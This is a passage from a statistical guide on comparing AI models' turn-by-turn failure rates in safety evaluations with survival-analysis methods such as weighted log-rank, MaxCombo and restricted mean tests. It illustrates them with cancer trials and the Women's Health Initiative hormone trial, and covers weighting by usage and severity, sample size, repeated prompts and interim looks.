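Restricted mean survival time was slightly longer with chemotherapy over the first six months and with nivolumab over the first twelve, but neither difference was significant. Twelve months was too short for nivolumab's later benefit to clearly outweigh the early deaths, although some patients had been followed for almost three years.

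### Testing an effect and its change together

A joint test checks for both an overall difference between groups and a change in that difference over time. Royston and Parmar (2014), in *An approach to trial design and analysis*, build one by adding the square of the log-rank Z to the statistic from the Grambsch–Therneau test, which tests for a trend over time in the Schoenfeld residuals. If the groups do not differ, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

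One example is a trial of penicillin for preventing repeated skin infections in 274 patients. The test for an overall effect narrowly missed significance (statistic 3.78, p = 0.052), and so did the test for a changing effect (3.80, p = 0.051). The joint test, which adds the two statistics, was significant (7.58, p = 0.023). Penicillin seemed to work well at first but to have lost most of its benefit after a year.

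In the ten-turn example, the log-rank part is 2.85², or 8.1. A similar test for a steady change in the difference from turn to turn adds about 68, for a total of 76. Most of the evidence that the models differ therefore comes from the change between early and late turns, which the log-rank test does not use.

The joint test loses some power when the hazards are proportional, because it also tests for a change that isn't there. Power is the share of trials in which a test detects the difference. Royston and Parmar measured this loss in a simulation with 5,000 trials for each of the changing effects.

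| | Constant effect | Growing effect | Fading effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank test | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Joint test | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The joint test has 7 percentage points less power than the log-rank test when the effect is constant and 13 points more when it grows. But the average effects were weaker in the trials with changing effects, with hazard ratios of 0.79 and 0.77 instead of 0.75, which is enough to explain the log-rank test's lower power there. The joint test makes up for the weaker average by using the change as additional evidence.

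The joint test needs a larger sample when hazards are proportional, so Royston and Parmar later proposed another combined test in *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials*. It joins the Cox test, which is nearly equivalent to the log-rank test, with a test of restricted mean time. In the ten-turn example, these two components point in opposite directions. A significant result from either the combined test or the joint test would show that the models differ, but not which is safer.

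### Logistic regression for turns

Many survival methods assume continuous time and need approximations when many events are tied. Turns are discrete, so an evaluator can model the hazard on each turn directly with logistic regression. The data contain one row for every turn on which a conversation is at risk, with the outcome recorded as 1 if the first unsafe answer comes on that turn and 0 otherwise. A basic regression is

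logit(h(t)) = α_t + β × m

where m is 1 for the new model and 0 for the baseline. As in Bogdanov and colleagues' regression for their waiting game, β, the difference in log odds, is the same on every turn. The standard score test of β = 0 is almost identical to the log-rank test, so it has the same blind spot when early and late differences cancel.

A model-by-turn interaction lets the difference change:

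logit(h(t)) = α_t + β × m + γ × m × (t − 5.5)

For ten turns, β is now the difference between the models halfway through the conversation, and γ is how much the difference changes per turn. The statistician David Cox suggested an equivalent term for continuous time, which Royston and Parmar describe. Testing γ = 0 shows whether the difference changes. Testing β = 0 and γ = 0 together is a joint test like the one above.

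A straight line poorly describes a difference that changes abruptly. In the ten-turn example, it would show the new model getting steadily worse from turn 1, when the change happens all at once at turn 6. Separate coefficients for turns 1–5 and turns 6–10 fit better, with odds ratios of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.38) and 2.58 (2.00 to 3.32), respectively. Together, these two estimates describe the reversal far better than any single Z in the table of test results.

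The evaluators would have to choose the two periods before seeing the results. If the new model's risk jumped at turn 4, some of its high-risk turns would fall in the early period, and the early odds ratio would understate its initial advantage. Fitting a separate coefficient for each turn would avoid this but needs many failures per turn. The new model has only about five on each early turn, so those estimates would be imprecise.

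Like hazard ratios, these odds ratios compare only conversations that have not yet failed. To decide which model does less harm overall, an evaluator has to convert the fitted hazards into survival curves and compare failure rates or restricted mean survival times.

### How the tests compare in simulations

In simulations, researchers know the true difference and can count how often each test finds it. The largest neutral comparison is *A Comparison of Statistical Methods*, which covered 10,608 scenarios with 2,500 simulated trials in each. The researchers published their protocol before programming the simulations and were not promoting a test of their own. Lin and colleagues used nine scenarios with 210 events each. In both studies, almost all the tests had error rates close to the intended 2.5% when the survival curves were identical, so the tests differed mainly in power.

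When hazards are proportional, the log-rank test is the most powerful, but the alternatives are often close. Lin and colleagues found that MaxCombo lost about 3 to 4% of power. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* found that the restricted mean test came very close to the log-rank test and did better than MaxCombo. The paper's main purpose was to promote a related test, but the restricted mean test was only a comparator.

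Both studies support late weights for late effects if the delay is long enough. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods*, where half of the control patients died within 12 months, the late-weighted test beat the ordinary log-rank test only when the treatment took at least four months to start working. It was the worst weighted test when there was no delay. MaxCombo did well across the whole range of delays.

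Results for the restricted mean test conflict. Lin and colleagues found that it usually beat the log-rank test when the effect was delayed, but in the larger study it usually had much lower power. The larger study's main analysis cut the restricted mean off at 24 months, so it missed some of the later benefit in the many trials that ran longer. The test performed about as well as the best tests in roughly a quarter of scenarios, all with high death rates, where most deaths happened before the cut-off. Its power therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the cut-off is late enough to include the period when the groups differ.

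For fading effects, Lin and colleagues found that the early-weighted test did best and the late-weighted test worst. MaxCombo again lost about 4% compared with the log-rank test. When the effect appeared in the middle and then disappeared, the (1, 1) weights did best and MaxCombo came second.

The tests differ most when the treatment effect reverses over time. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials with 500 patients per group in which early and late effects cancelled out. In their most extreme scenario, the treatment doubled the hazard for four months, cut it by 90% until month 13, and then raised it by 30%. After four months, about 45% of the treated group and 67% of the control group were still event-free. By month 13 the treated group was ahead, 41% to 27%, and by month 24 the groups were nearly equal, at 10% and 9%. MaxCombo detected a difference in nearly all of the trials, while the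 log-rank and restricted mean tests did so in about 5%, the rate expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues warn that MaxCombo is too sensitive when the aim is to detect an overall difference. Their concern is reasonable here, because neither treatment is clearly better over the full 24 months. But a 22-point gap after four months would be important to an evaluator if many users stopped at that point. MaxCombo correctly detects that the curves differ, but evaluators need another measure to decide which model is preferable.

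*The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* simulated a treatment that raised the hazard by 20% at first and lowered it by 40% later. All five tests it compared, including two versions of MaxCombo, lost power as the change moved from three months to two years. Combining tests does not help much if the evaluation contains too little data from after the change.

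*Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared tests on 18 data sets reconstructed from real cancer studies instead of on simulations. The log-rank test was significant in none of them, the standard restricted mean test in three, MaxCombo in seven and a "multiple-direction" test in eight. The multiple-direction test combines several weighted tests into one statistic without picking the largest.

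Dormuth and colleagues only selected studies in which the log-rank test had not been significant, so it was bound to do badly in this comparison. Nobody knows which of the 18 pairs of treatments really differed, so a test that gave more significant results was not necessarily correct more often. The study does show that the choice of test can change the conclusion, since at least one of the eleven tests was significant in nine of the data sets.

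Most of these studies imitate cancer trials, and AI evaluations may differ in ways that affect the ranking of the tests. In the main scenarios of *A Comparison of Statistical Methods*, 75% of patients had the event. If only 20% of conversations fail, early weights barely differ from equal weights, as in the ten-turn example. Hazards may also change more sharply from turn to turn than death rates do from month to month. *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* found that event rates that vary over time can worsen the loss of power from non-proportional hazards. Simulating a planned evaluation with hazards from a pilot would be more informative than the cancer results.

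When evaluators expect the difference to change but don't know how, a combined test seems the best default. According to *UKCTOCS update*, the organisers of UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, wanted a test for their long-term analysis that could handle a delayed benefit without predicting its exact timing. They chose the "versatile" test, which combines several weighted log-rank statistics, and kept a separate regression to estimate the difference in deaths after 5, 10, 15 and 18 years.

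An evaluator could do the same, using MaxCombo or a joint test to establish that the models differ and failure rates at several turns to show how they differ. If the decision depends on one measure, such as the failure rate after ten turns, testing that measure directly is simpler.

| Expected pattern | Suitable test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional hazards | Log-rank | Loses power if the difference changes over time |
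| Late effect | Late-weighted (0, 1), or MaxCombo if the timing is uncertain | Late weights nearly ignore early harm |
| Fading effect | Early-weighted (1, 0) | Almost the same as the log-rank test when few conversations fail |
| One period only | Logistic regression with periods chosen in advance, or (1, 1) weights if about half the conversations fail mid-test | Misses much of the effect if the chosen period is wrong |
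| Reversal | Joint test or model-by-turn interaction | Shows that the models differ, but not which is safer overall |
| Unknown | MaxCombo | Slightly weaker under proportional hazards, and gives no good estimate of the size of the difference |

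## How much should each period count?

Evaluators may give some turns more weight because they expect the models to differ there, or because harm on those turns matters more. Weights chosen to detect a difference don't measure how much the harm matters.

### How late weights can reward early failures

In the early-failure example, which is invented, two models each have 1,000 conversations of ten turns. The baseline's hazard is 2% at every turn. The new model's hazard is 10% on turns 1 and 2 and 1% afterwards. The late weight, taken from the (0,1) test, is the share of all conversations that have already failed.

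| Turn | Baseline: failed so far | New model: failed so far | New model: observed minus expected failures | Late weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | +40.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 19.0% | +37.5 | 0.06 | +2.25 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 19.8% | −4.4 | 0.11 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 20.6% | −4.3 | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 21.4% | −4.3 | 0.14 | −0.61 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 22.2% | −4.2 | 0.16 | −0.65 |
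| 7 | 13.2% | 23.0% | −4.1 | 0.17 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 14.9% | 23.7% | −4.1 | 0.18 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 16.6% | 24.5% | −4.0 | 0.19 | −0.78 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 25.3% | −4.0 | 0.21 | −0.81 |

The ordinary log-rank test adds up the unweighted differences, which total +44, and gives a Z of +4.3 against the new model. The late-weighted test gives a Z of −2.6, which is significant evidence in the new model's favour. It gives turn 1 zero weight, which removes the 40 excess failures there, and it also removes most of the excess on turn 2. Its result therefore comes mainly from the eight later turns, where the new model has the lower hazard. That lower hazard may not be a real improvement, since the new model's most fragile conversations could already have failed on the first two turns.

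Magirr and Burman (2018) explain in *Modestly weighted logrank tests* why the usual error rate does not guard against this mistake. A test with a 2.5% false-positive rate wrongly favours the new treatment in 2.5% of trials when the two survival curves are identical, but it can favour a treatment that is worse throughout more often than that. In the early-failure example, the late-weighted test would wrongly favour the new model in about three out of four evaluations, and more often with larger samples.

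Magirr (2020), in *Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology*, makes the fault easier to see by rewriting the test as a system of scores. Each conversation gets a score that depends on when it failed, and a model with a higher total does worse. A failure on turn t scores

w(t) − sum over s = 1 to t of w(s) × d(s)/n(s)

where w is the weight, d the number of failures and n the number at risk, both models together. A conversation that never fails gets minus the whole sum. The total over the new model's conversations equals its weighted sum of observed minus expected failures, so this is the same test in another form. In the early-failure example, the scores are:

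| Outcome of the conversation | Log-rank | Late-weighted (0,1) | Modestly weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on turn 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fails on turn 10 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Never fails | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.28 |

The late-weighted test counts a failure on turn 1 as nearly as good as no failure, and much better than a failure on turn 10. Few evaluators would agree with that ranking if they saw it stated explicitly.

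Giving early periods zero weight is sometimes harmless. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) gives the example of a personalised cancer vaccine, where both groups receive identical treatment while the vaccine is being made. A similar case would be two versions of an assistant that differ only in a memory feature that starts working in the second session. Any difference between them in the first session would be due to chance. But evaluators have to know this from how the systems work, rather than just suspect that the difference will come late.

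### Modest weights

Magirr and Burman's remedy is to let the weights rise only as far as the scores allow. They fix the score of every failure at 1 up to a chosen time and let scores fall after that, so that an earlier failure never counts as better than a later one. A convenient version has the weights

w(t) = 1 / max{S(t), 0.5}

where S(t) is the share of all conversations still free of the event after turn t. The weights start near 1, rise as conversations fail, and stop at 2 once half of them have failed. Because the late-weighted test starts at zero, its last weight can be any number of times its first. Here the last is at most twice the first.

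In the early-failure example, the modestly weighted test gives a Z of +3.8, which counts against the new model. Fewer than half of the conversations fail, so the weights never reach their cap and every failure scores 1. The test is then almost the same as comparing failure rates after turn 10, which also gives a Z of +3.8. Later papers by Magirr calculate the weights from survival just before each failure instead of just after it. This makes little difference when patients die one at a time, but with dozens of failures on the same turn it lowers Z to +3.5 and makes a failure on turn 1 score slightly better than one on turn 3. The original version therefore seems preferable for data recorded by turn.

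If the effect is late, the modest weights recover much of the power that the log-rank test loses. In one of Magirr and Burman's simulations, the log-rank test would have needed about 27% more patients to reach the same power. When the hazards were proportional, the modest weights were 96% as efficient as the log-rank test.

Tests that give later periods more weight do badly when the effect comes early and fades. Magirr simulated such a trial, in which the log-rank test detected the benefit 80% of the time. The modestly weighted test detected it 64% of the time if its weights rose for 12 months and 37% if they rose for 24. An evaluator who wrongly expects late harm and uses such a test could miss harm concentrated in the first few turns, though they would rarely conclude that the more harmful model is safer.

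In *Robust Modestly Weighted Log-Rank Tests*, Magirr and Öhrn (2024) propose running the log-rank test and the modest test together and taking the larger Z. The two statistics are so closely correlated that using both raises the significance threshold only slightly. In a lung cancer trial they reanalysed, the correlation was 0.97 and the threshold rose from 1.96 to 2.04.

Their simulations compare the combination with a milder late-weighted test, (0, 0.5), and with a MaxCombo of that test and the log-rank test. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test concluded that the new treatment was better, which is the wrong conclusion in the "worse throughout" rows.

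| | Log-rank | Modest | Log-rank + modest | Late-weighted (0, 0.5) | Two-part MaxCombo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most patients have the event** | | | | | |
| Late effect | 79 | 88 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Proportional hazards | 77 | 75 | 76 | 72 | 75 |
| Fading effect | 75 | 57 | 72 | 46 | 71 |
| Worse throughout | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| **Few patients have the event** | | | | | |
| Late effect | 79 | 80 | 80 | 86 | 84 |
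| Proportional hazards | 79 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Fading effect | 79 | 73 | 79 | 14 | 76 |
| Worse throughout | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 12.7 |

The combination does well in every row of the upper half, falling only 3 points below the log-rank test on a fading effect. The lower half is probably closer to a safety evaluation of a model that seldom fails. There the combination gains almost nothing on a late effect, because survival stays near 1 and the modest weights barely rise. Someone evaluating rare harms can use it without much risk but shouldn't expect it to reduce the number of conversations needed. The tests that gain power on rare late events also most often favor a treatment that is worse throughout.

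### Is MaxCombo safe enough to be the main test?

Much of this work answers a criticism by Freidlin and Korn (2019) in *Methods for Accommodating Nonproportional Hazards in Clinical Trials*. They argued that the new tests were not ready to be the main analysis of a trial that decides whether a drug is approved. To show the danger, they constructed an example in which a treatment is worse than the control at every point but has a high chance of beating it in a MaxCombo test.

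Roychoudhury and colleagues, who had recommended MaxCombo, rebuilt the scenario with 1,000 patients per group. About a third of treated patients die in the first five weeks, when their death rate is 16 times the control rate. The survivors then die at about three quarters of the control rate. After five years, roughly 26% of treated patients and 29% of controls are alive. MaxCombo indicated that the treatment was beneficial in 48.9% of simulated trials.

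They replied that such trials hardly ever happen. A safety committee would stop a trial in which a third of the treated patients died within weeks, and approval requires a clinically relevant benefit as well as a statistically significant result. In a milder scenario from Magirr and Burman, with 67% more deaths per month for six months and 13% fewer afterwards, MaxCombo favoured the harmful treatment in only 2.1% of trials. They also found that using gentler weights, such as (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), cut the earlier 48.9% to 1.8% with little loss of power.

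The gentler weights don't fully solve the problem, since they gave the 12.7% in Magirr and Öhrn's low-event simulations, where the treatment tripled the hazard for four months and only about 15% of patients had the event. The defence based on safety committees also applies poorly to AI. An evaluator who runs thousands of automated conversations overnight has no committee watching the first turns, and a model could plausibly fail often at the start.

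Magirr accepts the criticism of the (0,1) test and notes that MaxCombo has the same weakness because it includes that test. But he disagrees that trials should therefore use the log-rank test as a neutral default. The log-rank test also weights periods unequally, roughly in proportion to the number of events in each. In the ten-turn example, where the new model is safer for the first five turns and more dangerous for the last five, the last five turns get about 71% of the log-rank test's weight because most failures happen there.

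Magirr argues that no test is the most sensible in general when survival curves cross, because the choice depends on how people value short-term and long-term survival. Freidlin and Korn, whom Jiménez quotes, accepted alternatives to the log-rank test as secondary analyses but wanted more convincing evidence before replacing it as the main one. In 2025, *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* still found no consensus.

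Much of the danger comes from testing in only one direction. In the early-failure example, a one-sided MaxCombo test of whether the new model is safer would use the late-weighted Z of −2.6. This exceeds in size even 2.49, the threshold for four unrelated statistics, so evaluators would conclude that the new model is safer. With a two-sided MaxCombo test, they would use the early-weighted Z of +5.1 and conclude that the new model is worse. If evaluators want a one-sided test, the log-rank test combined with modest weights is a less risky choice. They should plot the survival curves in any case.

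### A real case: the Women's Health Initiative

The hormone trial that Hernán used to criticise hazard ratios had a monitoring plan that gave more weight to later events. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the plan was made and what happened when its assumptions failed. The designers expected hormones to prevent heart disease slowly, so they thought an early difference between the groups was more likely to be chance than a real effect. The weights rose linearly from 0 at the start to 1 after three years for heart disease, stroke and fractures, and after ten years for cancer and deaths.

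But the heart risk came early. By the figures Hernán quoted, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year, when the average statistical weight was about one sixth of its later value. In August 1998, a separate trial of the same hormones in women who already had heart disease reported more coronary disease in the first year of treatment. Interim data from the Women's Health Initiative also suggested an early increase, but the weighted statistics were insensitive to it. The independent safety board, which reviewed the data twice a year, asked for unweighted statistics alongside the weighted ones.

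By early 2000 the unweighted results for heart disease and stroke had passed the ordinary 5% threshold. The trial continued, but on the board's recommendation the investigators told participants about the early risks. The table shows the results as of February 2002. A positive Z means more events in the hormone group, which reverses the sign used by Anderson and colleagues. The last column gives the value at which, under the plan, the board would consider stopping the trial if an overall index also indicated harm.

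| Outcome | Weighted Z | Unweighted Z | Threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.23 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| Stroke | 2.33 | 2.41 | 3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.17 | 3.23 | 3.25 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 3.19 | 2.05 | 2.32 |

Giving later periods more weight nearly halved the evidence on heart disease and strengthened the evidence on breast cancer, which did develop slowly. The breast cancer result also triggered the end of the trial in 2002, about three years early. None of the four unweighted statistics had reached its threshold, although the one for blood clots was within 0.02. The weights therefore did not prolong the trial, and they sped up the detection of the breast cancer risk, but they concealed an early heart disease risk that participants needed to know about.

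The investigators then published unweighted hazard ratios for every outcome, partly because the heart data contradicted the assumption behind the weights. The ratio for breast cancer was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.59), and some critics doubted that the increase was real. Anderson and colleagues think showing the planned weighted analysis in the results might have prevented those doubts.

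An assistant can cause some harms much sooner than others. It can give dangerous medical advice in its first answer, while emotional dependence may take weeks to develop. Evaluators who give later periods more weight when measuring dependence have no reason to do the same for medical advice. An unweighted result for each harm would guard against a wrong guess about its timing.

### Weighting by actual use

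Weights that express importance can start from how far real conversations run. An unsafe answer on turn 9 harms nobody whose conversation ended on turn 4. In the ten-turn example, the new model's failure rate is 7.13 percentage points below the baseline's after five turns and 6.24 points above it after ten. Suppose that every real conversation lasts either five turns or ten. The new model then causes more failures only if more than about 53% of conversations run to ten:

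0.0713 / (0.0713 + 0.0624) = 0.53

With conversations of any length, the expected share that fail is

F_use = sum over t of G(t) × f(t)

where f(t) is the share of test conversations whose first unsafe answer comes on turn t, and G(t) is the share of real conversations that reach turn t. A provider can calculate G(t) from its usage records.

For example, suppose 80% of users continue after each turn, up to turn 10. About 13% of conversations reach turn 10, and the new model fails in 66 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the baseline. If 90% continue after each turn, 39% of conversations reach turn 10 and the new model fails slightly more often than the baseline, in 128 per 1,000 compared with 121. The two models fail equally often when about 88% continue. An evaluator who knows only that most users continue could not tell which model is safer.

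Testing the difference is simple if every test conversation runs to failure or to turn 10. Each failed conversation gets the value of G for the turn on which it failed, each safe one gets 0, and the evaluator compares the two models' averages. With 1,000 conversations per model, Z is −2.2 if 80% of users continue after each turn and +0.6 if 90% do. G(t) never rises, because every user who reaches turn 6 has also reached turn 5, so an earlier failure gets at least as much weight as a later one. Unlike the (0,1) test, these weights cannot reward early failures. In the early-failure example, the new model does worse whatever the lengths of the conversations, because more of its conversations have failed by the end of every turn.

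The calculation assumes that each turn of a long conversation is no riskier than a turn of a short one. This is doubtful if people with a medical problem talk for longer and ask more dangerous questions. Calculating F_use separately for each kind of conversation would help. Usage can also depend on the model. If people talk for longer with the new model, using the same G(t) for both models shows which is safer for the same use. To find which will cause more harm after release, each model needs its own G(t), which requires records from a trial release because the old records describe only the baseline's users.

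The same method works for weeks of use. Only some of the people who start using an assistant still use it in their twentieth week, so the early weeks get more weight unless most users stay.

### Severity, and who should set the weights

If failures differ in severity, each kind can have its own weight:

Harm = sum over t of G(t) × [sum over k of s_k × m_k(t)]

Here m_k(t) is the average number of failures of kind k on turn t per test conversation started, and s_k is the weight given to each one. Evaluators have to keep recording after the first failure, because otherwise a minor failure on turn 2 would remove the conversation from the data before a severe one on turn 6.

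Which model comes out safer can depend on the severity weights. In the ten-turn example, suppose that 5% of the baseline's failures and 2% of the new model's are severe, that no conversation fails twice, and that all conversations run to ten turns. Per 1,000 conversations, the baseline has about 9 severe failures and 174 minor ones, and the new model has about 5 severe and 240 minor. The new model does more harm than the baseline if a severe failure counts as much as 10 minor ones and less if it counts as much as 20, with the break-even point at about 16.

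Such weights are hard to defend. The planners of the Women's Health Initiative first intended to use an overall index of harm that weighted each disease by its burden. They gave this up because they could not settle on suitable weights and because some women would have several diseases. Instead, they measured the time to the first of several serious conditions and treated them all as equal. They still had to judge which conditions were serious enough to include, but this judgement was easier to see, and they made it in advance.

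Jiménez objects on ethical grounds that weighted hazard ratios imply that some patients' lives matter less than others'. The objection is strong when the weights depend only on time of death and were chosen for statistical power. It is weaker against severity weights, which compare kinds of harm and treat people alike. Weights based on use also count each real failure equally, and differ between turns only because fewer people reach the later ones.

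The developer of the new model seems wrong to set severity weights alone, because it gains from a favourable result. Specialists can judge how much damage a wrong dose or a leaked password does, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh one against the other. People who would bear the harm should help make that decision.

The Women's Health Initiative had a practical way to draw out such judgements. Before the board had to make any decisions, statisticians wrote scenarios for how the results might look with about two thirds of the data collected, some better than expected and some worse. Each member said whether they would stop the trial, continue it, or be unable to decide. The answers showed that members based their decisions mostly on heart disease and breast cancer, and the statisticians wrote the stopping rules to match.

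An evaluation panel could do the same with pairs of invented results, such as 5 severe and 240 minor failures against 9 severe and 174 minor, and choose which model it would rather release. The panel's choices imply a range for how many minor failures count as much as one severe failure. If that range is 3 to 10, every member would prefer the baseline in the example above, so they don't need to agree on an exact number. If it is 5 to 50, the preferred model depends on the weight used, and the evaluators should publish the break-even point of 16 with the failure counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

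## How large and how long must the evaluation be, and what does a null result show?

When an evaluation finds no difference between two models, they may be equally safe, or the evaluation may have recorded too few failures to detect a difference or stopped before one appeared. Running more conversations fixes the shortage of failures, but it can't reveal a harm that starts after the horizon.

### How many failures does a comparison need?

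The power of a log-rank test depends on the number of events, not the number of conversations. Three failures in a thousand conversations are too few to show which model fails more. The statistician David Schoenfeld worked out how many events a test needs, and Wang, Luo and Zheng (2019), in *A Simulation-free Group Sequential Design with Max-combo Tests*, give his formula for groups of any relative size. For two equal groups it becomes

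events = 4(z_α + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio that the evaluators want to detect. z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 1.28 for 90% power. Detecting a doubled hazard therefore requires 88 events, counting failures from both models.

The number of conversations needed to produce 88 events depends on how often the models fail. If their hazards are 2% and 4% per turn, about 26% of ten-turn conversations fail, and 170 conversations per model are enough. If the hazards are 0.1% and 0.2%, only 1.5% fail, and evaluators need nearly 3,000 conversations per model.

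Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that comparing failure rates requires similar sample sizes. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, close to the 4,400 that Schoenfeld's formula gives. Two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400 prompts. In Kaur's simulations, even a one-sided test would detect the same fall only 23% of the time with AdvBench and 19% with HarmBench.

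### What a late start costs

Schoenfeld's formula assumes a constant hazard ratio. When the ratio changes, the log-rank test responds roughly to an average of the log hazard ratios, which *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* weights by the number of events expected in each period. Suppose two models have the same hazard at first and the new model's hazard then doubles. If half of all events fall before the change, the average log hazard ratio is half of ln 2, equivalent to a constant ratio of 1.41. The formula divides by the square of the average log hazard ratio, so the test needs four times as many events as it would if the new model's hazard were double from the start.

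| Share of events before the hazard doubles | Average hazard ratio | Events needed, log-rank test | Events needed if the test ignores the early period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 88 | 88 |
| 25% | 1.68 | 156 | 117 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 350 | 175 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 1,400 | 350 |

The last column is for a test that gives early events no weight, which is safe only if the evaluators know when the harm begins.

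A reversal requires an even larger evaluation because early and late differences cancel. In the invented ten-turn example, where the new model is safer for five turns and more dangerous for the next five, 1,000 conversations per model produce 428 failures but give the log-rank test only about 81% power. Reaching 90% would take about 1,300 conversations per model.

The total number of events is therefore a poor target by itself. If a harm begins on turn 6, the test cannot detect it from failures on turns 1 to 5, even if there are 350 of them. Evaluators need to plan for enough expected failures in the late turns.

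### How long to observe

Evaluators can reasonably base the horizon on records of real use. If 90% of users continue after each turn, 35% of conversations run past turn 10 and about 5% run past turn 29. A ten-turn test would therefore miss the later part of about one conversation in three. If 29 turns are too expensive for every conversation, evaluators can run a random subset to turn 29 and stop the rest at turn 10. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can account for the early stops because they are assigned at random, but its precision after turn 10 depends on the size of the subset.

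The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice for cancer trials in *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends collecting long-term data when drug developers expect non-proportional hazards, and timing each analysis by the number of deaths instead of the calendar. An AI evaluation for late harms needs both a target number of failures and a minimum horizon, because a large enough sample can reach the target within the first few turns.

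### Repeated prompts

The calculations so far assume independent conversations. Evaluators often run the same prompt many times, though, and repeats of one prompt tend to turn out alike. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. The table shows four ways to run 1,000 conversations when ρ is 0.3.

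| Prompts | Conversations per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 |

With 50 prompts, further repeats add very little. Even an unlimited number would give only as much information as about 167 independent conversations (50 divided by 0.3). It is better to write new prompts, unless the evaluators need repeats to find out which prompts are fragile.

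The correction is too severe when both models receive the same prompts and the analysis compares them prompt by prompt. In the invented example where half the prompts are fragile, the new model halves the failure rate on every prompt, and the overall failure rates differ by about 10 percentage points. With 50 prompts and 20 attempts per model on each, the standard error of that difference is 2.0 points if the analysis pairs the results by prompt and 3.4 points if it doesn't. An analyst who treated all the attempts as independent would get 1.6 points, which is too small.

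Published results often lack the details readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

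### Looking at the results early

Evaluators may want to check the results before an evaluation finishes. If they test at five evenly spaced points and use the ordinary threshold of 1.96 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A group sequential design prevents this by scheduling the tests in advance and raising the thresholds. With one test halfway and another at the end, the widely used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are 2.80 and 1.98.

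Stopping an evaluation early because a model looks harmless is unsafe even with higher thresholds. In the ten-turn example, the log-rank Z after five turns is −6.7, far beyond any usual threshold. Evaluators who stopped there would declare the new model safer and miss the later turns on which it is more dangerous.

The simplest solution is to run every conversation to the horizon before analysing it. Evaluators can then stop after half the conversations, instead of halfway through every conversation, and still see the late period. In an automated test no user is at risk, so the main reason to stop early is to save money.

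Studies over weeks of use are harder because people join gradually. If they join evenly over eight weeks, only a quarter have more than six weeks of use when the eighth week ends, so a harm that begins in the seventh week of use would hardly show in the data. Evaluators could let a study stop early for harm, to protect participants, but not for apparent safety until enough people have reached the horizon. The FDA wants trials to check for harm early enough to limit patients' exposure, but it warns that early survival data can mislead when hazards are not proportional.

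The thresholds at each look depend on the information fraction, the share of the final information that is already available. For a weighted log-rank test, Wang and colleagues calculate this fraction by dividing the variance of the test's weighted sum so far by its variance at the end. The fraction therefore depends on the weights. For the ten-turn example it is:

| Data available at the look | Log-rank | Late-weighted (0, 1) |
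|---|---|---|
| All conversations, first five turns | 29% | 2% |
| All conversations, first eight turns | 73% | 36% |
| Half the conversations, all ten turns | 50% | 50% |

Halfway through the turns, the late-weighted test has almost none of its statistical information, so an evaluator who set the threshold as if it had half would be using the wrong design.

To plan interim looks when hazards change over time, evaluators write down the hazards they expect in each period. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* shows how to calculate from these the expected number of events, the average hazard ratio and the power at each look. If a harm is likely to start late, the calculation shows how little power an early look would have to detect it. Free software implements the method.

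MaxCombo, which uses the largest of several weighted tests, is more complicated because every look produces several correlated statistics. Wang and colleagues found a way to calculate the correlations without long simulations. For example, the correlation between the late-weighted test at the first look and the ordinary test at the second equals the correlation between the two tests at the first look multiplied by the correlation between the ordinary test's results at the two looks. This method holds for large samples when the models do not differ. When they do differ, it is approximate and works best if the difference is modest or events are infrequent. For a reversal as sharp as the one in the ten-turn example, evaluators should check the planned power by simulation.

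### Tests that allow a look at any time

A group sequential design does not suit evaluators who watch results as they arrive and decide as they go when to stop. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of the log-rank test that keeps its false-alarm rate however often evaluators look and whenever they stop.

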